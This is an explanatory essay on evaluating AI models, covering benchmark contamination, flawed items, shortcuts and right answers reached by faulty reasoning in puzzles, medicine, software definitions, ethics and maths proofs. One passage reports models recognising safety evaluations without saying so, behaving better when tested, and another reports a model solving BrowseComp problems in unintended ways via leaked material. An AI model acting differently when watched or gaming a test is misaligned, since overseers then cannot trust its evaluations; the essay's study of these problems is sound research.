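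Ten models then answered the items. On MMLU, they averaged 85% on the items found online and 75% on the rest. *BenchMarker* concludes that contamination tends to inflate scores, but its results are mixed. In eight of the 12 benchmarks, the models did slightly worse on the items found online. The search agreed with human annotators on 71% of items and mostly erred by missing contaminated ones, which would make any real difference harder to detect. An item found online may also be absent from a model's training text, or may be easier than the others.

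Badly written items had the opposite effect, and more consistently. The program checks each item against 19 rules that educators use, such as having only one correct answer and making the wrong options plausible. The models averaged 75% on items that broke at least two rules and 83% on the others, and they scored lower on the badly written items in all 11 benchmarks that allowed a comparison. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The correct answer is listed as "zero", but "does not change" is listed as a wrong option. A model that understands the physics can easily choose that option and be marked wrong, which is a false negative. Removing the badly written items moved some models by up to two places in the ranking of ten.

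A benchmark can contain some items that models have memorised and others that they get wrong despite knowing the material. These two effects partly cancel in the total score, so a plausible total is not evidence that either effect is small.

The surest protection against memorised items is to use ones that have never been public. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, using 21 multiple-choice questions about relative motion. They tested the models between December 2025 and January 2026, before the questions had appeared online in any form, and asked each model every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. GPT-5.2 averaged 73% with reasoning off and 85–86% with it on. The 267 first-year physics students who took the test averaged 62%.

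Memorised questions cannot explain these scores, though textbooks cover the underlying physics. The study does not show how much contamination raises scores on older tests, because it did not include a matched set of public questions.

Tufino and colleagues also examined the written reasoning behind right and wrong answers. On a question about the water surface in a container on a frictionless slope, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 attempts but was right every time, because the mistake concerned one of the wrong options. On a similar question with friction, GPT-5.2 (with reasoning off) was right once. It wrote that the water surface would be steeper than the slope, which is physically impossible, and reached the correct option only because it also misread the picture.

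Misread pictures also caused false negatives. About 84% of students correctly answered a question about a drone flying at right angles to a boat, but GPT-5.2 failed it in all 30 attempts. It misjudged the drone's direction in the drawing, then applied the correct physics to the wrong geometry. This failure should count against the model in a test of whether it can help a student with a diagram, but not in a test of physics knowledge.

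A safety test has the same defect as a contaminated exam if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's awareness of being evaluated as significant and "not always verbalized", so reading the chain of thought will not always reveal it. When Anthropic earlier suppressed the internal signals of such awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, it found modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

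### Available shortcuts and used shortcuts

If a model answers an item correctly with part of it missing, a shortcut is available. The model may still have used the intended method when it had the whole item.

The scores limit how much the shortcut can explain. GPT-5 answered 66.3% of the 175 NEJM items correctly with the image and 37.7% without it, so it must have got at least 28.6% of the items right with the image and wrong without it. These items make up at least 43% of its correct answers with the image. For the remaining 57% or less, the comparison cannot show whether GPT-5 used the image. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images.

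A model may use a shortcut on a problem it could have solved without one. In an updated system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. After Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran the problems, the model still solved eight.

A model that fails without the image may still rely on something irrelevant in it, such as a label that one hospital puts on its scans of very ill patients.

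To find out whether an answer depends on the right evidence, an evaluator has to change that evidence and keep the rest of the item the same. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) points out that a correct answer cannot show that the model used the image if the image never varies. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced chest X-rays with ones for which the opposite answer was correct. Four systems that did use the image still kept about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong.

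## Asking a model for its reason

An evaluator can ask a model to justify its answer, as two-tier test items do with students. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) proposes bringing this format from education into model testing under the name Explanation Multiple-Choice Question Answering (Explanation MCQA). The model picks one of the listed options and explains in its own words why that option is right. The evaluator scores the choice against a key and studies the explanation.

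They expect asking for explanations to have two benefits. A poor explanation for a right choice would expose a gap in the model's knowledge, and a strong explanation for a wrong choice could earn partial credit on subjective questions, where several options may be defensible. In their example, a model is asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of. It picks "fuel" but then explains that all three are forms of energy, so grading only its choice would suggest that it didn't know this.

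The proposal still lacks a way to measure whether an explanation is good. Balepur and colleagues name factuality, plausibility (how convincing the explanation is) and faithfulness as the qualities to measure. In the proposal, "faithfulness" means that the explanation supports the answer, but later in the paper it means that the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. If a model guesses an answer and then writes a valid argument for it, the explanation is faithful only in the first sense. Rewarding plausibility is risky, since they cite evidence that people rate models' explanations above those of paid human writers, and that convincing explanations mislead users when the model is wrong.

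### Listed or written reasons

As with students, asking a model to pick its reason from a list makes marking easy, but the list may give hints. If the model writes its own reason instead, the grader needs to understand the subject.

In *MalAlgoQA*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2024) tested how well models can match an answer to the reasoning behind it. They used 807 mathematics and 290 reading questions for school pupils, each with four options and the reasoning that leads to each one. For example, someone who works out 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 from left to right gets 13 instead of 11. The researchers gave the model one option and asked it to pick the matching reasoning from the four. This differs from a two-tier item because the model doesn't justify its own answer.

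On the mathematics questions, GPT-4o identified the reasoning behind 95.7% of the right answers and 66.1% of the wrong ones. GPT-3.5, an older model, identified 86.3% and 14.7%. Its score on wrong answers is below the 25% expected from random choice among four options, so something must have drawn it away from the matching reason. Most likely, it chose the sound reasoning, which looks best whichever answer the model has to explain. In a two-tier item, a model with this habit would choose the sound reason however it had reached its answer. Joint accuracy would then equal answer accuracy, and the reason tier would not detect any right answers held for wrong reasons.

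Recognising a reason can also be easier than finding the answer. GPT-3.5 answered 52.9% of the mathematics questions correctly when it had to reply without any working, but it identified the reasoning behind the right answer for 77.1% of them when the researchers supplied that answer. So on roughly a quarter of the questions, it recognised the reasoning for an answer it had not found.

Some lists contain wording that reveals the match. One question asks how many times larger the area of a square becomes when its three-inch sides each grow by three inches. The reasoning for the right option, 4, ends with the statement that the new area is 4 times the original. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reproduces an item from the same collection in which the right reasoning begins with the words "Correctly ordered". A model can use these cues without doing any mathematics.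 The models in the 2024 study are long out of date, and current ones would probably do better on the wrong answers, but they would also find the cues at least as easily.

### Before or after the answer

A model writes its reply from beginning to end, so a reason can influence the answer only if it comes first. Asking for the reason first may improve the answer, in which case the score no longer measures how the model performs when nobody asks for a reason. Asking for it last avoids this, but the model may just defend the answer it has already written. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) accordingly treats short justifications that accompany an answer as a different kind of evidence from the step-by-step text a model writes while working.

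A model that uses a chain of thought may work out its reason before it answers, even if the visible reply gives the answer first. An evaluator could grade the chain of thought instead, but companies often release only a summary of it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) had to exclude the GPT-5 and Gemini series when grading reasoning because only summaries were available.

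### A general rule or a justification of one case

A reason such as "It's the soda can, because that's the only drink" justifies one answer. A general rule covers every item of a certain kind, so a grader can test it on new cases to find where it fails, and can also check whether it leads to the answer the model gave. For example, "Cross out the matching digits" correctly turns 16/64 into 1/4, but it also turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the answer is 1/2.

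However, few tasks have such a rule. A diagnosis or a moral judgement rarely follows from anything that can be stated in two sentences, so evaluators in those fields have to assess justifications case by case.

### Rules for grid puzzles

Beger and colleagues chose ConceptARC, a set of puzzles where the natural reason to give for an answer is a rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". It is a simpler relative of ARC, which François Chollet published in 2019 to measure humanlike abstract reasoning.

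The researchers tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all released in 2025. The models received each puzzle either as an image or as text, with a number from 0 to 9 standing for each colour, and had to return a rule followed by the finished grid. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three classes:

- **Correct-intended:** the rule fits the examples and uses the concept the puzzle was built around.
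- **Correct-unintended:** the rule fits the examples in some other way.
- **Incorrect:** the rule does not fit the examples.

When four people independently classified 192 of the rules, any two of them agreed on 84.8% on average.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom shapes. Claude gave this rule. o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, which does not fit every example, so its rule was incorrect. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes from smallest to largest, settling ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples but is not the intended one, so it was correct-unintended.

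Gemini's rule can fail when a shape changes colour. In a grid of four equal-sized shapes with colours 1, 5, 7 and 2 from top to bottom, it removes the shapes with colours 1 and 2, which are the top and bottom ones, as intended. If the top shape's colour changes from 1 to 8, the intended rule still removes the top and bottom shapes, but Gemini's removes the shapes with colours 2 and 5 and leaves the top one. The colour numbers are arbitrary labels that someone looking at the coloured grid would not see.

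Gemini's rule produced the wrong output on the real test grid, so a test that scored only the answer would have caught it. A rule that Claude gave for another puzzle would have passed such a test, because it happened to give the right colour on the test row. In that puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often, sort them by number, and return the second lowest. For the row 3, 5, 8, this correctly gives 5, but for 5, 3, 8 it also gives 5, although the middle colour is 3.

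These results are for puzzles presented as text, with a moderate reasoning allowance and access to Python. The last four columns divide up the correct grids.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
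| Humans (shown images) | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini rested on unintended or incorrect rules, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for humans. If only intended rules count as sound, o3's joint accuracy is 0.756 × 0.727, or 55%.

If only incorrect rules count as unsound, the unsupported share falls to between 6% and 9% for the models and 4% for humans, and Claude goes from having the lowest share among the models to the highest. Most of the gap between models and people therefore depends on whether unintended rules also count as unsound.

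The human figure is also uncertain. The researchers could not classify 19% of the human rules behind correct grids, often because the rules were unclear. Excluding them raises the share of human rules that were unintended or incorrect from 7% to 9%. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, about the same as for o3. That is very unlikely, but the true figure could well be above 9%.

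The human participants saw the puzzles as images, so they had no colour numbers to exploit. Nobody has tested whether people would use similar tricks on text versions. Beger and colleagues concede this, but reply that they are disputing the inference from a high score on text puzzles to humanlike abstraction. That inference is unsafe whatever people would do with the numbers.

A model's rule for a given puzzle also varies between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times each, the rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54–56% of the puzzles, although the overall rates barely changed. The study is therefore better evidence of a model's general tendencies than of how it solves any particular puzzle.

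Puzzles presented as images gave the opposite result: the models stated more sound rules than they produced correct grids.

| | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put a shape slightly out of place. Someone who looked only at the grids would conclude that Gemini understood about one puzzle in seventeen, but the rules it stated suggest that it understood nearly one in four. The reason tier exposed these false negatives.

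### Whether an unintended rule is a fault

Beger and colleagues accept that non-human reasoning can be valuable, for instance in finding patterns in protein sequences. They object to unintended rules because AI systems that work with people need concepts that people can follow and that carry over to new situations. Millière and Rathkopf, by contrast, argue that an unfamiliar method may be just as general as a human one.

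Some of the rules are hard to classify. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule erased any magenta cell next to an empty area that reaches the edge of the grid. Connection to the edge is a good definition of "outside" and works for enclosures of any shape. But the rule erases single cells rather than whole objects, so a large magenta shape on the outside would lose only the cells on its border.

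In the published results for the text puzzles, o3 produced the right grid 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule and 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. The figures are 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. All these rules fitted the examples, and the models' grids nearly always followed their rules, so many of the unintended rules must have failed to generalise to the new grid. Part of the difference may come from harder puzzles, which could make both unintended rules and mistakes more likely. Even so, an unintended rule is a sign that the next answer may be wrong, whether or not the rule itself counts as a fault.

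A small follow-up suggests that GPT-5.2, a later model, also depends on colour numbers, like the three models in the main study. Replacing the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" lowered its accuracy from 77–81% to 63–67% on the original ARC puzzles, and from about 23% to 13–17% on the harder second version. The model may have been relying on numerical patterns, or rows of punctuation may simply be harder for it to read.

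### Diagnosis and clinical reasoning

*Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on 207 questions from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4V had to describe the image, then give the relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. It got 81.6% right, compared with 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up.

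Physicians then judged each part of the model's rationale, using the journal's official explanation as a reference. At least one part was flawed in 35.5% of the right answers, so joint accuracy was about 53%. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the right answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%.

Some of the flaws are more serious than others. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but failed to attribute two skin lesions, seen from different angles, to the same disease. That error hardly matters to the diagnosis. In another case, it reached the right answer without a sound reason for ruling out a condition that affects the pupils in the same way, which leaves the answer unsupported.

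The 35.5% figure also depends on who judged the reasoning, and usually only one physician judged each question. In specialties where the physicians had answered more questions correctly themselves, they also found more flaws in GPT-4V's reasoning. Physicians who knew less may have missed some flaws, which would make the figure too low. Nobody judged the physicians' own reasons, so there is no human figure for comparison.

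In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) scored diagnosis and reasoning separately. They wrote 180 short case descriptions without answer options and gave them to five models in English and French. The models had to state the diagnosis before the reasoning. Two physicians gave up to 3 points for the diagnosis and up to 15 for the reasoning, which covered the use of the patient's data, outside medical knowledge, alternative diagnoses, logical structure and expression.

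Better reasoning went with better diagnoses for every model, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.75. The correlations don't show how many right diagnoses came with poor reasoning, and the study does not report joint accuracy, but the separate scores set limits on both. In English, o3, the strongest of the five models, got full marks for the diagnosis in 85.8% of ratings and for logical structure in 75.3%. If a sound reason means full marks for logical structure, joint accuracy must lie between 61% and 75%, and between 12% and 29% of right diagnoses lacked a sound reason. The researchers released all their scores, so anyone could calculate the exact figures.

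That figure would not necessarily mean much. The two physicians agreed fairly well on the diagnosis but hardly at all on whether a model had considered suitable alternatives. The scale also gave full marks for outside knowledge to a model that used none, so a very short justification could get points by default.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a larger study, reached a more optimistic conclusion. It compared diagnosis and reasoning scores for ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, over 3,033 combinations of case and model. The two scores never differed by three or more points, and the study concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching. That goes too far, because a model could recognise a disease from a superficial pattern and still write the standard justification for it. The models were justifying diagnoses they had made, and a reason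 scored well if it cited the relevant patient data and closely matched an expert panel's reasoning. A model relying on a superficial pattern could meet both criteria because it would know which findings doctors normally cite.

High reasoning scores do not guarantee a correct diagnosis either. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* graded 1,008 chains of thought from 17 models on a ten-point scale. Models with higher reasoning scores tended to diagnose more accurately, but GPT-OSS 120B averaged 8.9 points for reasoning and got only 56.4% of its diagnoses right, below the median.

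*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) sensibly recommends giving a right answer with seriously invalid reasoning a low mark for reasoning. It also advises against treating any mark as proof that the stated reasoning caused the answer. To establish that, an evaluator would have to change the evidence or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### Software terminology

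In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) used items with only two possible answers, which are easy to guess, so the reason matters more. They made a false version of each of 4,618 definitions from an international standard by deleting a phrase or replacing words with related ones. For instance, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure and training of a neural network, and the false version omits "of a neural network". Each model had to say whether a definition was correct and then explain why.

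For each model, the researchers read 200 explanations, half of them for right verdicts and half for wrong ones. The last two columns show how often a right verdict came with a wrong reason.

| Model | True definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Wrong reason, right acceptance | Wrong reason, right rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% | 20% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 2% | 0% |
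| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.2% | 96.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 16% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 16.3% | 96.2% | 16% | 12% |

Across both kinds of definition, Opus 4.6 had an answer accuracy of 69% and a joint accuracy of about 58%, so roughly one in six of its right verdicts was unsupported. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 gave no wrong reasons in 100 right verdicts. With reasoning off, it gave 14, perhaps because it had to give its verdict first and then justify it.

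The table also shows how a reason tier can make a model look better than it is. On the false definitions alone, GPT-5.2 with reasoning on looks nearly perfect, since it rejected 96% of them and its sampled reasons were all sound. But it also rejected two thirds of the true definitions. Checking the reasons for its right answers did not reveal this habit, because a model that finds fault with almost everything will often name the real fault when there is one.

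Some wrong verdicts came with sound reasons. When GPT-5.2 with reasoning on rejected a true definition, its criticism was accurate in 62% of the sampled cases, but it held the definition to a higher level of precision than the standard requires. Opus 4.6 was too lenient. In 62% of the sampled cases where it accepted a false definition, it addressed the alteration or noticed it and then treated it as acceptable.

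In these cases, a good reason next to a "wrong" answer is sometimes a sign that the item is at fault. One definition marked false describes demand paging as moving pages out of auxiliary storage only when needed, omitting the standard's detail that they go to main storage. Opus 4.6 accepted this definition and mentioned main memory in its explanation. The researchers treat this as a case where the model brought up the missing detail and then disregarded it, but the shorter definition is arguably correct too.

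### Moral judgement

Many moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so an evaluator can't calculate answer accuracy or joint accuracy and can score only the model's reasons. *MoReBench* (2025) scores reasons on 1,000 dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal out of kindness, and the user asks whether to eat it. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

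Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases, at least 20 per case. They gave each criterion a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage a response, to +3, for something essential. Another language model then checked which criteria a model's chain of thought met.

If the criteria favoured one verdict, the benchmark would be scoring answers rather than reasoning. To test this, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference, so the criteria do seem to be neutral between conclusions. The result also helps in interpreting low scores, because even careful arguments by experts averaged just over half the maximum of 1.

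On *MoReBench*, the chains of thought of 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, satisfied on average 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about logically weighing one consideration against another. In one dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to identify that players who rely too heavily on a tutor may think less for themselves and so do worse in tournaments. A model can evidently give harmless advice without weighing the dilemma well. Scores on mathematics, coding and general reasoning benchmarks did not predict scores on *MoReBench*.

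Scoring by criteria favors longer texts because they mention more. In three of the five model families, the smallest model had the highest overall score, possibly because small models spell out steps that larger ones take without writing them down. After a correction for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families. For models such as GPT-5, the researchers could grade only a summary of the chain of thought, which may have left out considerations that were in the full version.

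## Checking the derivation behind a correct final answer

Researchers have measured right answers held for wrong reasons most thoroughly in mathematics and engineering. Problems in these fields usually have a short final answer that a computer can compare with a key. Solving them also produces a worked solution, which can serve as the reason tier without an extra question. A grader can check that solution line by line, because each line should follow from the ones before it. Mathematicians will agree that a step that divides by zero is invalid, though they are more likely to disagree about how much a solution may leave out. Medical reasoning can be harder to grade because physicians may disagree about whether a model considered suitable alternative diagnoses.

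Even a flawless solution may not be how the model found its answer, but it does show that the answer has support.

### Four checks on inequality problems

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) introduced IneqMath, a benchmark of 200 new olympiad-level problems. Contest medallists wrote the problems, and the researchers left out the easier ones. A proof has no short answer to compare with a key, so each problem instead asks for either the largest or smallest constant for which an inequality holds, or the relation (such as ≤ or =) between two expressions.

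One of the practice problems asks for the largest *C* such that, for all real numbers *a*, *b* and *c*,

√(*a*² + (1 − *b*)²) + √(*b*² + (1 − *c*)²) + √(*c*² + (1 − *a*)²) ≥ *C*

The smallest possible total is 3√2/2, or about 2.12. A solver can find this answer by setting all three numbers to 1/2, which gives that total, and trying a few other values, which give larger totals. But this doesn't prove that no other values give a smaller one.

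A proof has to cover every case. One proof treats each square root as the length of one stretch of a path. Together the three stretches lead *a* + *b* + *c* units to the right and 3 − (*a* + *b* + *c*) units up, so the path always ends on the line *x* + *y* = 3. The shortest distance from the starting point to that line is 3√2/2, so no path can be shorter than that. A solver who tried a few values gets the same full marks on the answer tier as one who proved the result.

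To tell them apart, Sheng and colleagues used four language-model graders, each of which looks for one kind of flaw:

- **Toy cases:** the solution draws a general conclusion from a few examples.
- **Logical gaps:** it skips a step or asserts something without support.
- **Approximation:** it replaces an exact value, such as √2, with a rounded one in a way that affects the derivation.
- **Calculation:** it contains an arithmetic error. The grader turns the calculations into computer code and runs it.

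The benchmark's "overall accuracy" is a joint accuracy, because it counts a solution as correct only if the answer is right and all four graders pass it. Grok 3 mini, a model from early 2025, had an answer accuracy of 71.5% and a joint accuracy of 6.0%. Its unsupported share, the fraction of right answers whose solutions failed at least one grader, is therefore (71.5 − 6.0) / 71.5, or 92%. For o1, from late 2024, the two accuracies were 62.5% and 8.0%, so the unsupported share is 87%.

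In these runs, each response could contain at most 10,000 tokens (pieces of words), and some models evidently ran out before they reached an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 7% of the answers right under that limit and 68% with 30,000 tokens. The public IneqMath leaderboard includes runs with higher limits:

| Model | Token limit | Answer accuracy | Joint accuracy | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
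| Grok 4 | 40,000 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 89% |
| o3 | 40,000 | 72.0% | 37.0% | 49% |
| Grok 3 mini | 10,000 | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30,000 | 68.0% | 43.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 30,000 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 29% |
| o1 | 10,000 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |

Grok 4 would rank first by answer accuracy and GPT-5 second to last, but GPT-5 leads the whole leaderboard by joint accuracy, with Grok 4 far behind. A higher token limit did not help every model, since o1 scored 7.5% with 40,000 tokens. In February 2026 the leaderboard listed no model newer than August 2025, so it had no results for 2026 models.

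### Missing steps and wrong steps

A solution that fails the toy-case check gives a bad reason for its answer, while one that fails the logical-gap check may give a good but incomplete reason. The published scores give only lower limits on how many correct answers failed each check.

Grok 3 mini gave the right answer in 71.5% of its responses, but only 24.0% of all its responses passed the toy-case check. So at least 47.5% of its responses, or about two thirds of its correct answers, were right but failed the check. The same arithmetic gives at least 45% for o1. These models often reached the right answer by trying a few values instead of deriving it.

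With 30,000 tokens, GPT-5 passed the toy-case check in 95.5% of its responses. Its most common fault was a logical gap, which appeared in 31% of responses. Grok 4 had logical gaps in 86% of its responses and in at least four fifths of its correct answers.

Whether a gap in a derivation makes the answer unsupported is debatable. Published proofs skip steps that their readers can fill in, and how much they can skip depends on who those readers are. A model may also have worked out the missing step in a chain of thought that the grader didn't see. A grader who treats every gap as a wrong reason will therefore penalise models for writing tersely.

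Sheng and colleagues told the models to solve each problem with "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps". In an inequality problem the proof is usually the hard part, and a solution that states the best constant without deriving it leaves that part out. Most teachers would not assume that a pupil who wrote only "the minimum is clearly at *a* = *b* = *c*" could prove it.

When a derivation skips a step, an evaluator should judge it by how much work the missing step would take. If a competent reader can fill the gap in a line or two, the derivation is merely incomplete. If filling it would take most of the work of solving the problem, the written solution gives no evidence that the model could do that work. An evaluator can also ask the model for the missing step, although a model that supplies it may have worked it out only after being asked.

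Sheng and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own solutions to 40 of the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's joint accuracy rose from 43% to 48%, or about two more problems. The gain should have been larger if most of its faults had been omissions it could easily repair. But 40 problems is a small sample, and a model may miss a gap it could have filled.

### Proofs graded by people

Human graders can judge which omissions matter. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 people grade 5,062 proofs by six language models for 1,010 competition problems. The graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for secondary-school students, or had reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, under guidelines that defined how many omissions and small mistakes a correct proof could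 contain.

Most of these problems ask only for a proof, so they have no final answer to grade separately. For 112 of them, however, the original competition scored only the final answer. Dekoninck and colleagues collected solutions to those 112 problems that had the right final answer and had the graders check the proofs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar answer accuracy, but when the researchers also required a valid proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. About a third of its correct answers therefore lacked a valid proof if that figure is a share of all its answers, or about two fifths if it is a share of only the correct ones.

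Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the whole collection included an admission that the model could not prove its answer. All but five of those came from o3, the model with the large gap between answers and proofs, and even o3 gave an incorrect proof more often than it gave such an admission.

### Proof competitions since 2025

*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. At the time, models scored about as well as top human competitors on contests that check only the final answer. But when expert graders marked the full solutions, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 25% of the points, and the other models' scores were negligible. Models have improved a great deal at writing proofs since then.

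By the summer of 2026, the best models had nearly perfect scores on a harder competition, the IMO. In *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, describes giving the 2026 problems to several models without internet access. The graders did not know which model had written each proof. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper model, scored 30, one point above the gold medal cutoff. Six problems are a small sample, and Cline warns that changing the prompt or repeating the attempts could shift the scores.

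Research problems were harder for language models. In June 2026, a group of mathematicians released results from the second round of First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research-level problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model scored 6 out of 10. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the number of basically right solutions at six or seven. Stronger models have come out since.

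We can't calculate an unsupported share from these scores, because a proof problem has no separate final answer that a model could get right by luck. But the scores mean that the very low joint accuracies from 2025 no longer describe the best models. Even a model that writes complete olympiad proofs for graders may still take shortcuts when only the final answer counts.

### Miracle steps

To find out how a faulty derivation reaches a right answer, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined solutions from a small model. They had trained it from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model, by rewarding only correct final answers. Four people analysed its false positives on four sets of competition and school problems, and sorted the faults into six types:

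| Type of fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero, when *x* turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from examples | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and concluding that *n*² + *n* is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct *x* = 1003 after some confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |
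| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, when it is | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value of *x* | 15 |

The types of fault differ in severity. The most common one in the table is often only an omission, such as forgetting to check that *x* is not zero, which the solver can fix by adding one line. A miracle step is more serious because it replaces the whole derivation.

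One solution contains three of the six faults. The problem asks for every pair of functions *f* and *g*, from positive integers to positive integers, that satisfies this equation for every *n*:

*g*^(*f*(*n*))(*n*) + *f*^(*g*(*n*)+1)(*n*) = 1 + *f*(*n* + 1) − *g*(*n* + 1)

Here the superscript is the number of times to apply the function, so *f*²(*n*) means *f*(*f*(*n*)). The only solution is *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1.

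The model first tries *f*(*n*) = *n* with *g*(*n*) = *n*. For *n* = 1, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, so it rejects the pair. It then tries *f*(*n*) = *n* + 1 with *g*(*n*) = *n*, which also fails. On the third attempt it tries the correct pair without any working to suggest it, which is the miracle step. It finds that both sides equal 2 when *n* = 1, then declares the pair a solution for every *n*, generalising from one example.

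The model still has to show that no other pair works. It assumes that *g* is always 1, which reduces the equation to *f*²(*n*) + 1 = *f*(*n* + 1), and then substitutes *f*(*n*) = *n*. Here *f*² means applying *f* twice, which gives *n*, so both sides equal *n* + 1. But the model reads *f*²(*n*) as *n* squared and gets *n*² + 1 = *n* + 1, which it correctly rejects as false for most *n*. It then concludes that its pair is the only solution.

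Mang and colleagues class this misreading as an error that doesn't affect the answer, but it is more serious than that. If the calculation were right, it would prove the model's answer wrong. The model gave that answer anyway, so the argument evidently didn't influence the answer.

The model may have had access to the answer from the start. When the researchers made it answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely responses for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The right answer was among the model's 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems where it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% for its other false positives.

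Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorised some of these answers during its early training, but they acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. The model might also have used a problem's wording to narrow down the possible answers. Either way, it could have reached the answer without the derivation it wrote.

Larger models made such mistakes too. The researchers assembled 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They then gave these questions to four leading models of 2025:

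| Model | Correct answers with flawed reasoning | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

The researchers chose the questions because they provoke false positives, so the rates on ordinary problems should be lower. The samples are also small. With 4 cases in 29, GPT-5's underlying rate on such questions could plausibly be from 6% to 31%.

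### Training on final answers

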